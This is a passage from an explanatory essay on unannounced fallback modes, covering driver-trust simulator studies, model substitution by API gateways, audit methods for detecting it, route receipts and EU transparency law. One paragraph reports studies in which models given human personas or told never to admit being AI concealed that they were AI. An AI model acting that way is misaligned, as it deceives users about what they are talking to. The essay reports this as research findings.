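The manufacturer sets most of those limits. It could declare that the system is designed only for maps less than 300 milliseconds old, and the system would then have to tell the driver whenever it detected an older one. The definition also includes conditions that affect the system's ability to work as intended, which could cover an overload. But the examples the regulation lists are outside the car, such as road types, fog, darkness and other road users. The regulation also treats temporary restrictions, such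 as a lower top speed, as a normal way to respond to difficult conditions.

Declared performance is a firmer test. Manufacturers must state the highest speed at which the system can avoid hitting a pedestrian standing in the lane, and the system must succeed in at least 90 per cent of the corresponding tests. If a fallback lasted for minutes and the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian at the declared speed, the manufacturer would struggle to argue that the system was still within its limits.

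A system could run in a milder fallback for the whole trip without notifying the driver, as long as it stayed active and the car still met its declared performance. The fallback wouldn't have to appear in the yearly report either, because the required figures count the times a system switched itself off, not the hours it spent in a degraded mode.

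## Does signalling a degraded mode improve trust and behaviour?

UN Regulation No. 171 requires certain cars to alert their drivers to failures, on the assumption that drivers who know about them will act more safely. Psychologists have tested this assumption, mostly in driving simulators. Their results depend heavily on what the signal looked like and on whether they asked drivers how they felt or observed what the drivers did.

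### Trust that matches the system

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system only as much as its reliability at that moment justifies. A company that only wanted to increase trust would have little reason to disclose when its product is less reliable. *How system failures and ransomwares affect drivers' trust and attitudes* (Payre, 2022) describes how people can overtrust an automated system and use it even though it is unreliable, or distrust it and leave it off even though it works.

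*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, uses a term from earlier research, the "resolution" of trust, to describe how well a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A person can be right about a system on average and still not know which of its answers are weak.

An assistant might be right 95 per cent of the time normally and 80 per cent during a fallback. If one answer in ten comes from a fallback, it is right 93.5 per cent of the time overall. A standing notice can at best bring a user's trust to that average, which is slightly too low for normal answers and far too high for fallback answers. A notice on each fallback lets the user trust those answers less than normal ones.

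A fallback notice is useful only if the user responds to it sensibly. Suppose a wrong answer wastes ten minutes of the user's time, and checking an answer takes one minute and catches every error. If 5% of normal answers are wrong, an unchecked one loses the user 0.5 minutes on average, which is less than the minute needed to check it. If 20% of fallback answers are wrong, the average loss rises to 2 minutes, and checking becomes worthwhile.

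| What the user does | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|
| Gets no notice and never checks | 0.65 minutes |
| Gets no notice and checks everything | 1.00 minute |
| Gets a notice and checks only the fallback answers | 0.55 minutes |
| Gets a notice, discards the fallback answers and spends five minutes redoing each one | 0.95 minutes |

Compared with never checking, a user who responds sensibly to the notice saves six seconds per answer, and one who overreacts loses 18 seconds. Both trust the fallback answers less than before, so a questionnaire about trust might not distinguish them. If the fallback were right 92 per cent of the time instead of 80, the expected loss from not checking a fallback answer would be 0.8 minutes, which is less time than a check takes. The notice would then not change what a sensible user does, and the fallback would not be material for this purpose.

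### Drivers who get no warning

Researchers who study automated cars call a failure silent when the car doesn't announce it, often because its software hasn't detected it. A silent fallback differs because the software made the switch itself. But the two can look the same to the driver, who has to notice any problem unaided in either case.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured how well people take over when automated steering fails without warning. Twenty volunteers supervised a simulated car that steered itself around a bend at about 18 miles an hour. On every run the steering developed an error and the car began to drift. Some drifts would have taken it off the road in a little over two seconds, and others in nearly twenty. The volunteers had to keep the car on the road, and they took over by pulling a paddle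 behind the steering wheel.

They nearly always managed it. The car left the road nine times, in 0.25 per cent of the runs. The researchers' model gives the average time a driver still had in hand when taking over, in seconds:

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

The time available is how long the car would have taken to leave the road if nobody had intervened. With three seconds available, drivers took over after about 1.6 seconds on average and had 1.4 to spare, while with six seconds they took over after 3.5 and had 2.5 to spare. Drivers kept a larger margin when a failure was gradual, but they also let it run for much longer before acting. When they also had to listen for certain letters in a stream of speech, they took over about 0.1 seconds later and their reactions varied more.

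These conditions were favorable because there was no traffic, the volunteers were looking ahead, and after a few runs they knew that something would go wrong. Mole and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers who don't expect to take over need about a second longer. They added that second to their model and simulated a car that stopped turning on two typical bends, one on a rural road at 60 miles an hour and one on a motorway at 70. The car left its lane in more than three-quarters of the simulated failures. This prediction is plausible, and it suggests that a warning could help in many cases. Other experiments are needed to measure how much it would help, because none of these volunteers received a warning.

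### A missing turn signal and a ransom demand

Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, compared a failure that drivers weren't told about with an obvious one. They recruited 38 people, of whom 37 finished. Participants rode in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway while doing a word-search puzzle on paper. Each person took three 12-minute drives. In one, nothing went wrong. In another, the turn signals failed to appear on the car's displays while it was overtaking. In the third, a ransomware message filled the central touchscreen as the car began to overtake. The message addressed participants by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect the personal details they had typed in earlier.

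The car drove equally well every time and never asked anyone to take over. Nobody took over in the drive without a failure. Six people took over after the silent failure and nine after the ransomware. The paper's abstract presents this as a difference, but it was not statistically significant. Only one of the six had noticed the missing turn signals, so the other five were presumably reacting to something else, perhaps the overtaking itself.

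The puzzle gave a clearer result. Significantly more people went back to it after the silent failure (32) than after the ransomware (24). Payre and colleagues argue that returning to a side task is a sign of trust, since people who are worried about the car will watch the road instead.

Answers to the trust questionnaires, however, did not differ significantly between the three drives. People who took over reported less trust than those who didn't, but they may have been warier from the start. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* (Payre, 2022), an earlier paper on what seems to be the same experiment, instead says that reported trust fell after both failures, especially after the ransomware. The word-search puzzle is therefore the main evidence that an explicit failure does more damage to trust.

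It's debatable whether the loss of trust was a mistake. The car was still driving normally, so there was no need to take the wheel, but someone who learns that criminals have reached the touchscreen may reasonably wonder what else they can reach. The people who took over steered less steadily than the automation, and one of them crashed four seconds after the ransomware appeared.

The experiment can't separate the effect of notifying people from the effect of the message's content. The two failures were different faults, and only one was an attack. A fair test would have kept the turn-signal fault and added a message such as "Turn signal display not working. The car is driving normally." That message would be much closer to a fallback notice than a demand for Bitcoin is, and it might not have led anyone to take over driving.

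### Showing how sure the car is

Displays of uncertainty are calmer, and show how uncertain the car's readings are before anything has gone wrong. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a schematic face with an uncertain expression, which appeared among the car's instruments in unclear situations. The drivers had other tasks to do, and only some of them saw the face.

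When the automation failed, drivers who had the display kept a longer time to collision, which is the time left before a crash if nobody changes course or speed. They knew more about the car's fallibility, yet they rated their trust in it higher and were more willing to accept it.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show different levels of uncertainty. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers who had the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, but took over faster when needed. They also trusted the car less, the opposite of what Beller and colleagues found.

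Both displays seem to have made driving safer, so the trust ratings are a poor guide to which was better. The ratings may also measure different things, since a driver who sees a car signal uncertainty could trust its driving less but trust what it reports more. The form of the display may also affect trust, because a face that appears only in unclear situations reassures the driver whenever it is absent, while a row of bars is a constant reminder that the system's confidence is never complete.

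Kunze and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a notice about a degraded mode. Their 34 participants rode through fog in a simulated self-driving car for 20 minutes while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Fog scatters the pulses that some of a car's sensors rely on. One group saw the car's uncertainty as an animated heartbeat, with a number beside it:

| Visibility | Heart rate shown |
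|---|---|
| About 1,000 meters | 50 beats a minute |
| 700 meters | 80 |
| 400 meters | 110 |
| 90 meters | 140 |

The screen also turned red for half a second whenever the rate went up. The automation failed once, and the car prompted everyone to take over with seven seconds left before a collision.

People with the heartbeat display matched their trust to the conditions better than the others, looked at the road more when uncertainty was high, and took over more safely. The researchers had told both groups in advance that automated cars can fail and what would happen if this one did, and both groups got the same emergency warning. This makes the comparison especially useful, because it shows that the live display improved on an emergency warning combined with something like a standing notice.

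However, participants who had to monitor the heartbeat reported a higher workload and did worse at the search task. This may be a good trade-off in a car, because someone who searches a tablet less is probably watching the road more. But for someone following a lecture through live captions, monitoring an indicator takes attention away from the lecture.

Fog also differs from a computing problem in that drivers can see it. The heartbeat confirmed what was visible through the windshield, which may have made it easier to believe and to learn. A display might be more valuable for a hidden problem, such as an overheating processor, since the driver has no other way to know about it, but people might also take longer to trust an indicator they can never check against the road.

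### Preparing people beforehand

Explaining possible failures in advance may reduce the loss of trust when one happens. Payre and colleagues cite a simulator study in which trust fell after malfunctions if the car had given little information about itself. Average trust dropped only from 5.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale after the car announced a malfunction and pulled over, and it had almost recovered by the next rating. Trust barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67, in a second group that had learned beforehand why such malfunctions happen and had practiced one. The preparation had not made them noticeably warier at the outset.

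With 11 and 12 people in these groups, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested each group's drop separately, but not whether one was larger than the other. If the effect is real, it should reassure companies that worry about frightening customers. But steady trust is only desirable if people learned nothing new from the malfunction, and those who had practiced one had less to learn.

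A standing notice in the terms of use is much weaker preparation than the drivers in the simulator received. They were told a specific cause (glare from large white surfaces disrupting the sensors) and felt the car slow down and stop. Hardly anyone who accepts a translation app's terms has knowingly heard its degraded mode.

### When an explanation makes things worse

*Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities* (Schneider, 2025) reports four experiments with passengers in fully automated vehicles, who cannot take over. In the second, people watched a recorded shuttle ride in a simple simulator. Half of them also saw live explanations in colored light, text and graphics laid over the view of the road.

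The explanations helped passengers understand the ride. They also raised the average rating for feeling in control from 2.7 to 3.7, although neither group could control anything. Ratings of safety hardly changed. The increased feeling of control wasn't calibrated, and a company could produce it without improving the vehicle or disclosing more about its faults.

In the interviews, 12 of the 20 passengers who had explanations remarked that the shuttle was slow to detect situations, compared with 2 of the 20 who had none. Those without explanations were more likely to say that it drove slowly. The graphics seem to have let passengers see that some of the delay came from the software rather than from cautious driving. Of these experiments, this one came closest to making latency visible to users, though it did so by accident.

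Passengers who saw no explanations during the ride rated the experience negatively. After reading about the ride in a phone app, they rated it neutrally, roughly level with passengers who had explanations throughout. A late explanation can apparently repair an impression, but it would not help someone who needed to act during the ride.

Schneider's fourth experiment had a less encouraging result. In it, 113 participants watched a five-minute drive on video online, and another eight rode in a real car with a hidden driver. In three ordinary situations, the car reported what it had detected, such as a traffic light. In three others, it made a harmless mistake. It waited ten seconds for a pedestrian who didn't want to cross, mistook parked cars for the end of a traffic jam, and stopped for a stop sign printed on an advertising poster. Everyone got a short message each time, and 69 of the online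 participants could ask for more detail, usually a picture with the relevant object outlined.

| Online participants' responses | Ordinary situations | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to take over | 74 of 339 (22%) | 243 of 339 (72%) |
| Asked for more detail, if they could | 53 of 207 (26%) | 95 of 207 (46%) |

People clearly noticed that something was wrong and wanted to know why, but the detail didn't help. After a mistake, 71 per cent of those who could request the detail wanted to take over, compared with 73 per cent of those who couldn't. The detail also didn't make failures any less unpleasant.

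Schneider's explanation is that the car had not detected its own error. A passenger who asks why the car has stopped at a poster, and is shown the poster outlined as a stop sign, learns only that the car has confidently misidentified it. Explanations that help when a system works can expose its limits when it fails, which Schneider calls an information dilemma.

Software in a fallback mode can avoid this dilemma by reporting that it used an approximate method, because that report doesn't depend on the judgment that went wrong. For example, a car can correctly report that its map is half a second old even when the map is wrong. The dilemma still applies to a system that estimates how good its fallback answer is, because the estimate may be as wrong as the answer.

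The detail may also have been useless because passengers could not act on it. In a car with no steering wheel, a passenger who wants to take over can't, however much they know about the mistake. A notice on a translated paragraph, by contrast, can come with the original text or a button to try again.

Participants in the experiment who found the system more transparent also felt more in control, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.58. But giving people the option of more information did not significantly raise their ratings of the system's transparency. A company that found the same correlation in a customer survey might wrongly conclude that a notice would make its customers happier.

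### Knowing which mode is active

Some cars have several automated modes that place different duties on the driver. A driver who mistakes one for another may stop watching the road when it is unsafe to. In *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*, Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which participants missed a silent failure of the automation and ended up on the hard shoulder.

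To design a better display, the researchers reviewed earlier work and ran five small studies with a total of 146 people. They concluded that a car must continuously show its current mode and the time left in it, without overloading the driver. Ambient light combined with icons worked well. They then refined the design with 18 people in virtual reality, who understood it easily and found it undemanding. That method is meant to find and fix design faults, so it gives little idea of how drivers would have managed without a display.

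Mode displays make sense in these cars because the driver has a different task in each mode. In one mode the driver must watch the road the whole time, in another must be ready to take over at short notice, and in a third may go to sleep. A language model's name doesn't indicate what the user should do. A programmer who sees that Gemini CLI has switched from Pro to Flash can use that information only if they know how the two compare on different tasks. "Simpler model in use, check the code more carefully" would be closer to what Tinga and colleagues have in mind.

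Even a clear label may not change what people do. Most Claude Code users stayed on the lower effort setting after Anthropic made the setting more prominent, though this wasn't a randomized experiment.

It would be difficult to show the time left in many fallback modes. A car's software can often determine in advance where a stretch of motorway ends, but Bing can't predict how long a surge in search traffic will last.

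### People working with language models and other AI advice

Outside driving, most research on reliance concerns the explanations that accompany an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a large preregistered experiment in which people's reliance on a language model depended on what its explanation contained, particularly on whether the explanation was inconsistent. The paper also says that the problem of getting people to rely on AI appropriately remains unsolved, despite many earlier attempts using accuracy figures, statements of uncertainty and training materials.

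An inconsistency can alert users to an error even when the system discloses nothing. When ConvFill's small model makes a remark that the large model's facts then contradict, the listener learns that one of the two is wrong. Most fallbacks produce no such contradiction. PACE's cached answer to a slightly different question is internally consistent, and so is a condensed translation that has lost a qualification. Users who judge answers by their consistency will therefore miss many of the cases in which a notice would be most useful.

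*Adjust for Trust* (2025) is about people who trust an AI adviser too little. When the system offered supporting explanations only when a user's trust was low, users rejected good advice 13 to 31 per cent less often than with no explanations, and their final decisions were 10 to 19 per cent more accurate. Showing explanations all the time was less effective. In one task it made users with low trust reject more good advice, and in two others the benefit disappeared once the researchers counted all interactions, apparently because users who already trusted the adviser relied too heavily on the explanations.

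So the same words can help one user and mislead another, depending on how much each already trusted the system. Unlike the explanations in *Adjust for Trust*, a fallback notice tells people to rely on the answer less, so it should most help users who trust the assistant too much and could harm those who already doubt it. An assistant can't reliably tell these users apart, although it could ask them once how much they want to know.

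*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that tracks trust step by step during an interaction. It compares a score for the person's trust with a score for the machine, and treats the person as overtrusting the machine when their score is higher. The gap can narrow because the person's trust falls or because the machine's score rises. When the system corrected its output for people who trusted it too much, the gap narrowed on all six occasions, mainly because the correction raised the machine's score. When the system explained its output instead, the gap narrowed on only one of four occasions, and people's trust rose on three of the four when it should have fallen.

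As a side effect, people's trust rose after five of the nine corrections and fell after three. The falls may have happened because a correction can reveal a flaw people had not noticed. A notice could similarly make someone who was content with a search page suspicious by revealing that it took less work than usual, even if the page is fine. However, the numbers are tiny, and the intervention most like a fallback notice, a message about uncertainty, was used only once with a person who trusted the system too much, and it narrowed the gap in that case.

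These results also suggest that replacing a rough answer with the full one a few seconds later, when the system can, is preferable to relying on a notice. Replacement improves the output and leaves the user nothing to interpret, while a notice depends entirely on the user's judgment.

### From simulators to late answers

None of these experiments told people that an output came from a faster method because the usual one would have been late. The closest was Kunze and colleagues' heartbeat display, which showed uncertainty about what the sensors could detect. Uncertainty and fallback often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A language model can have low confidence in an answer even when it took all the time it needed, while a small fallback model can produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

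The findings about uncertainty displays probably carry over best to a car that stays in a degraded mode for minutes, such as one with an overheated computer. As with the fog, the condition lasts, the software can detect it, and the driver can respond. A single late frame is over before a driver could react, so the findings don't apply to it.

It's less clear how the driving results apply to text and speech. A person reading a translated contract is in no immediate danger and has time to look at the original. Instead of taking the wheel, they can check the answer, ask again or wait. These take little time or effort, so overreacting is less dangerous than in the ransomware experiment. But most individual answers also matter less, so people have less reason to respond to a warning at all.

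Unlike the failures in these experiments, fallback answers are also usually fine. In the earlier example, a user who checks ten fallback answers will find that eight were right. The checks are still worthwhile, because they take ten minutes and catch two errors that would have wasted 20. But eight of the checks will seem wasted to the user, who may well stop making them, as people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. A simulator session with a single failure can't show whether that happens, because the change takes weeks of use.

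A direct test would need four groups. Two would get normal answers and two would get answers from a fallback, and one group in each pair would see a notice that a fallback was used. Showing the notice with a normal answer separates the effect of the words from the effect of the weaker answer. If people in that group check as often as those who see the notice with a fallback answer, and find nothing wrong, the notice is wasting their time. Researchers would have to explain the false notice to them afterward. The main measures should be how often people check and how good their final decisions are, with ratings of trust as a supplement.

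Such a test would have to be much larger than the simulator studies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the share of people who check their answers, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p)/d²

people, where p is the average of the two shares and d is the difference between them. If 20 per cent check without a notice and 30 per cent with one, that comes to 16 × 0.25 × 0.75/0.01 = 300 people per group, or 1,200 in all. Kunze and colleagues had 34 participants altogether, though each one supplied many measurements.

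Comparing people who are told about a degraded mode with people who aren't is expensive in a simulator but easy online. If Microsoft showed a notice to half of the people in one of its tests of Bing's degraded states, it could find out within days whether the notice made them reword their searches more, look further down the page or leave. It would take longer to learn whether they still paid attention to the notice after seeing it 20 times.

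## Which part of the system knows about a fallback, and can outsiders check?

A system can disclose a fallback only if some part of it records the fallback. Bing's services do this by logging the current state with every page of results. In an assistant built on a language model, the record is in the serving software, which receives each request and decides how to process it. The model writes the replies, and it normally gets no information about what the software decided.

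### What a model can find out about itself

A language model works from the text it receives, mainly the operator's instructions (the system prompt) and the conversation so far. The software chooses which model gets that text, how many of the model's layers to run and how precisely to store its numbers, but none of these choices appears in the text. If the main model is overloaded and the software sends a request to a smaller one, the smaller model receives the same text the main one would have, including any earlier replies the main one wrote.

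Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether models can identify themselves. They asked four open models questions such as "Who are you?", 500 times each, and did the same with quantized versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and time. The models gave only a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked about their size or quantization, they answered correctly less than 5 per cent of the time, and often refused or made up a figure. Newer models may be better at describing themselves, but they still can't report information they don't have.

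Models also tend to repeat what is in their instructions. When Cai and colleagues told three of the models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models named their real family and developer much less often. A commercial assistant's system prompt may also name a model. If the software falls back to a smaller model without updating the prompt, a user who asks which model is answering will probably get the wrong name.

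The software could instead add a line to the instructions, such as "You are a smaller model standing in for the usual one," so that the model could answer correctly when asked. The line would have to stay in the conversation, because the main model may be back by the time the user asks why an earlier answer was so thin.

### Why a record of the switch doesn't measure the loss

A record of the switch, like FALCON's stale flag, doesn't show whether a particular answer is worse as a result. To find out, the software would have to compare that answer with the full method's, which it had no time to compute.

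*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the loss in accuracy from a model switch can depend on the question. The researchers studied shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the requests go. One of them seemed to be answering requests for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When they tested Qwen by itself, it scored 42.9 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against GPT-4o-mini's 44.6, but only 3.3 per cent on competition mathematics, against 14.4. The same switch could therefore be material to someone with a mathematics problem and make almost no difference to someone with a chemistry question.

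Answers can also be much worse when the model's name is right, so a customer who checks only the name can miss the problem. All three services the researchers tested appeared to run Gemini 2.5 Flash when a customer requested it, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent through each of them, compared with 83.8 per cent through Google. The researchers couldn't determine why.

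An operator can later estimate how much worse the fallback answers were by rerunning a sample of the questions with the full method when demand is low. This gives an average for each kind of question, but it comes too late for the user who relied on the answer.

### The model's words or the interface

An assistant can disclose something in its own words, or the software around it can display a message. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare these options for a different fact, whether the user is talking to an AI. They recommend that the model itself say it is an AI whenever a user asks directly. The company deploying the model can leave out an on-screen label, and a phone call has no screen. A model trained to answer the question honestly can do so in any product.

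In tests with 7,000 text interactions and 42,000 voice interactions, models given ordinary instructions often disclosed that they were AI. They disclosed this much less often when their instructions gave them a human role, such as a woman called Jane, and instructions never to admit being an AI could suppress disclosure almost entirely. Disclosure rates also varied considerably between providers and between text and voice.

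Getting a model to disclose a fallback would be harder than getting it to disclose that it is an AI. A developer can train a model to disclose that it is an AI because this is true in every conversation. Whether a fallback is active can change from one minute to the next, so the software would have to send the model the current status each time, and the model would have to include it in its response. Judging by the results for AI disclosure, the model might well leave it out when a company's instructions discourage mentioning it.

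A fixed message from the software is more reliable than the model's own words. Gemini CLI used such a message about slow responses, and on a phone call the software could play a recorded sentence before the model's reply. The model's own words are more useful for follow-up questions, such as whether to ask again later. An assistant could use both, as long as they draw on the same record.

### Service tiers

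Developers who build on another company's model already get some information with each answer. OpenAI sells a faster service called Fast mode, which it called priority processing until July 30, 2026. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Fast mode*, the system may process some requests at standard speed and prices if a customer's traffic grows too quickly. The response then has "default" in its service_tier field. Microsoft uses the same field for its own priority processing and may also move requests to the standard tier when demand peaks.

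The field can also return "default" when a program never requested Fast mode. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, the value alone therefore doesn't establish whether a fallback occurred or why. A developer has to compare it with a record of what the program requested.

OpenAI calls this falling back, but standard processing is slower and no less accurate, so it isn't a fallback in the sense used here. The delay can cause one, though. Suppose the developer of a voice assistant pays for Fast mode, and OpenAI processes a request at standard speed. The reply may miss the assistant's deadline, and the assistant may then switch to a smaller model. OpenAI's field would show the slower tier but not the switch, which happened in the developer's software.

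### Route receipts

Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, proposes combining such fragments into a "route receipt", a short record of how a system handled one request. Each receipt has ten required fields. Four identify the format, the receipt, the request and the time. The other six record:

- whether the model's name refers to a fixed version or one that can change
- whether a fallback occurred
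- whether a safety measure affected the answer
- what kind of region processed the request
- whether the answer is complete
- what the provider has left out of the receipt, and why

Optional fields record the requested and actual model, the requested and actual service tier, the amount of reasoning, the tools used, and whether the software shortened the input. If a customer asked for priority and got standard capacity, the receipt would show both tiers and the reason, which would remove the ambiguity in OpenAI's field.

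If the goal is to disclose fallbacks, making the models' names optional seems like a mistake, because a valid receipt could record a fallback without identifying the model that took over. Schmalbach lists no field for the age of a cached answer or for layers that the software skipped, although providers could add their own fields.

A receipt is also useful when no fallback has occurred. In Schmalbach's hypothetical example, a legal tool summarizes a contract and misses an exception to one of the obligations. The receipt shows no fallback and no change of tier, so the engineers can rule out both. It also shows that the model's name now refers to a newer version than the one they tested, which turns out to be the cause.

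Schmalbach expects that most casual users will never look at a receipt, and would show them at most a brief label such as "fallback used". Developers would see which model answered and a general reason for any fallback. Administrators would see totals, such as how often fallbacks happened, and auditors would get the fullest record. The provider could hide sensitive details from any of these groups but would have to mark what it had hidden.

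Schmalbach also surveyed the documentation of eight platforms and serving systems as it stood on April 29, 2026. None described a complete per-answer record that a customer could keep and use elsewhere.

| Platform | What customers or operators can see | What the documentation lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Service tier, web searches, citations | A general record of fallbacks |
| Anthropic | Service tier, web searches, citations | The full path of any fallback |
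| Amazon Bedrock | Service tier, model chosen by automatic routing | The region that handled each request |
| Google Vertex AI and Gemini | Fixed and changing model names, routing settings | A record of how the system served an answer |
| Microsoft Foundry | Routing modes, notices about a model's retirement | A record for each answer |
| OpenRouter | The model that answered after a fallback | A single combined record |
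| vLLM and SGLang (for running one's own models) | Settings, logs or performance figures, for the operator | A record that travels with the answer |

OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, comes closest to disclosing fallbacks. The survey covers only documentation, so it does not show how often these systems fall back.

A more basic weakness of receipts is that the provider writes them. The provider could falsify them or make an honest mistake, as Perplexity did when a bug displayed the wrong model's name.

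### How outsiders test which model answered

Outsiders who don't want to rely on the provider's records have to identify the model from its answers. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, did this with 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography. Each answer had to list reasoning steps and then give a result. They measured features such as the number and length of the steps and whether the result was right, and used answers from each model's official service to train a classifier to recognize the model.

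They used the classifiers to test ten gateways, services that offer many companies' models through a single account. On OpenAI's own service, the classifier recognized 97 per cent of GPT-5's answers. On the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13 to 97 per cent and was below half on three. The researchers found nothing in the gateways' public documents that disclosed such behavior.

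They also held 25-turn conversations in which they told the model a name and a preference early on and asked about them later. Over five conversations, GPT-4o passed all 15 checks on the official service but only six on one gateway. The gateway may have used a weaker model or silently removed earlier parts of the conversation to save computation, and the test can't show which.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three shadow APIs. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers resembled those of a different model from the one advertised, and in three more they matched the advertised model unusually poorly. When the researchers tested their method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged those running the advertised model 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, 24 tests would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance can't explain the result.

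Some of the mismatches look like a way to save money. Two of the services answered requests for GPT-5 with text that resembled the output of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But in four of the 11 cases, the answers resembled those of a larger or newer model than the customer had requested, which is harder to explain as saving money.

Both audits are good evidence that customers of unofficial resellers and gateways often don't get the model they ask for. They aren't evidence about the companies that make the models, because the audits used those companies' official services as the standard of comparison. The audits also can't show why a service switched models. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider might substitute a model to increase its profit or because the requested one is overloaded, and only the second would be a fallback.

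### Why mild changes are hard to detect

The more similar two models are, the more similar their answers. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish models from their quantized versions. The classifiers were right between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The same kind of classifier distinguishes unrelated models about 98 per cent of the time, and larger and smaller models from one family about 80 per cent of the time.

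Changes this hard to detect often do little harm. Quantizing the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 lowered its score on a broad knowledge test only from 78.2 to 77.8 per cent. But quantizing the 8-billion-parameter version lowered its mathematics score from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent.

Honest providers' outputs also differ, because they choose different settings and hardware. Even when Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness in how models choose words, the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of the same model on the researchers' own machines. A tester therefore has to allow for some variation, and a provider can hide a substitution within it.

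A fallback is harder to detect when a service uses it for only some answers. One statistical test compares a batch of answers from the suspect service with a batch from the genuine model. When Cai and colleagues replaced a fifth of the answers with ones from a quantized model, the test flagged the batch about 5 per cent of the time, which is how often it would flag a batch entirely from the genuine model.

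Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, found a way to separate substitution from ordinary variation. They run the advertised model on their own computer, which is possible only if its developer has published it, and calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Each answer gets a score:

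z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A provider's settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, tend to shift all the scores together. The researchers therefore first adjust the temperature in their own calculation until the scores average about zero. If another model wrote some of the answers, a few will still have very high scores. The test flags the service if more scores are above 3 than the genuine model would normally produce under a range of legitimate settings. In one version with 200 short answers, the limit was seven.

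To test the method, they mixed answers from cheaper models into genuine ones. When one answer in ten came from a cheaper model, the method used 200 requests and caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 setups. Two older methods, which they adapted for comparison, caught nothing in the main setups with short answers. The new method wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time.

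The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setup, the test detected it no more than 7 per cent of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. A provider might find an older release an attractive fallback, and customers would have little chance of noticing.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, detect substitute models by asking for random digits or coin flips. Each language model fails to be random in its own way, so even short strings can identify it. When a substitute gave 30 per cent of the answers, 80 requests were enough to detect it 85 per cent of the time on average across 218 pairs of models. That average excludes 54 pairs that were harder to tell apart, often because the models were closely related.

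They could also tell apart providers of the same open model in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to differences in quantization and low-level software. Text can therefore reveal quantization in some cases where Cai and colleagues' classifiers couldn't detect it. But a test this sensitive may also flag an honest provider that runs the advertised model on different equipment.

### Catching a fallback while it lasts

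Fallbacks have an extra advantage over constant substitution, which is that they come and go. Zhang, Zhang and Qin analyze a simple case in which some of the substitute's answers contain a telltale sign that the main model never produces. If a share *e* of answers comes from the substitute, and a share *q* of those contain the sign, the chance that *m* requests reveal nothing is:

(1 − eq)ᵐ

Suppose a service falls back for one hour a day, and half the fallback answers contain the sign. An auditor who spreads requests evenly over the day needs 143 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Five are enough during the busy hour, but the auditor has to know when that is, and some of Bing's surges lasted only about ten minutes. Without such a clear sign, the number of requests needed can grow with 1/e² instead of 1/e, where e is the share of fallback answers, so halving that share would quadruple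 the number of requests.

A test that asks for a few random digits could miss a fallback that only slow requests trigger, because the request takes so little computing that it would rarely run out of time. Cai and colleagues also warn that a provider could recognize test questions and always send them to the full model.

Providers could make checking much easier by publishing the probabilities behind each word, which change more noticeably than the words themselves, although an auditor would still need a copy of the model for comparison. Alternatively, they could run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that can prove which software and model it ran. When Cai and colleagues tested this with 64 simultaneous requests, the first word took 79 milliseconds instead of 68, and total output fell by about 3 per cent. Customers would no longer have to rely on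 the provider's claim about which model answered, though they would have to trust the chip maker.

### What EU law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as certain software for hiring or for use in medical devices, to give their customers more information. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, a web page with the current text and a summary, these systems must be transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use them, to understand the outputs and use them appropriately. Providers must also supply clear and comprehensive instructions. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.13*, a compliance guide, lists accuracy, performance characteristics and human oversight among the subjects the instructions must cover.

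These duties don't apply yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for systems that are high-risk because of the product safety laws in Annex I.

Article 13 doesn't mention fallbacks, so it is unclear whether a provider has to mark each affected output. A provider could argue that the instructions need only explain when the system falls back and how accurate it is in each mode. But a hospital that receives an unmarked result can't tell which accuracy figure applies, and so can't easily interpret the result. This is a good argument for marking each output. A route receipt could carry the marker, although Schmalbach notes that receipts alone wouldn't satisfy the law.

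Even on the stricter reading, the marker would go to the hospital, not the patient. Most systems that fall back every day, such as search engines and translation apps, are unlikely to count as high-risk.

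## Is an unannounced fallback dishonest?

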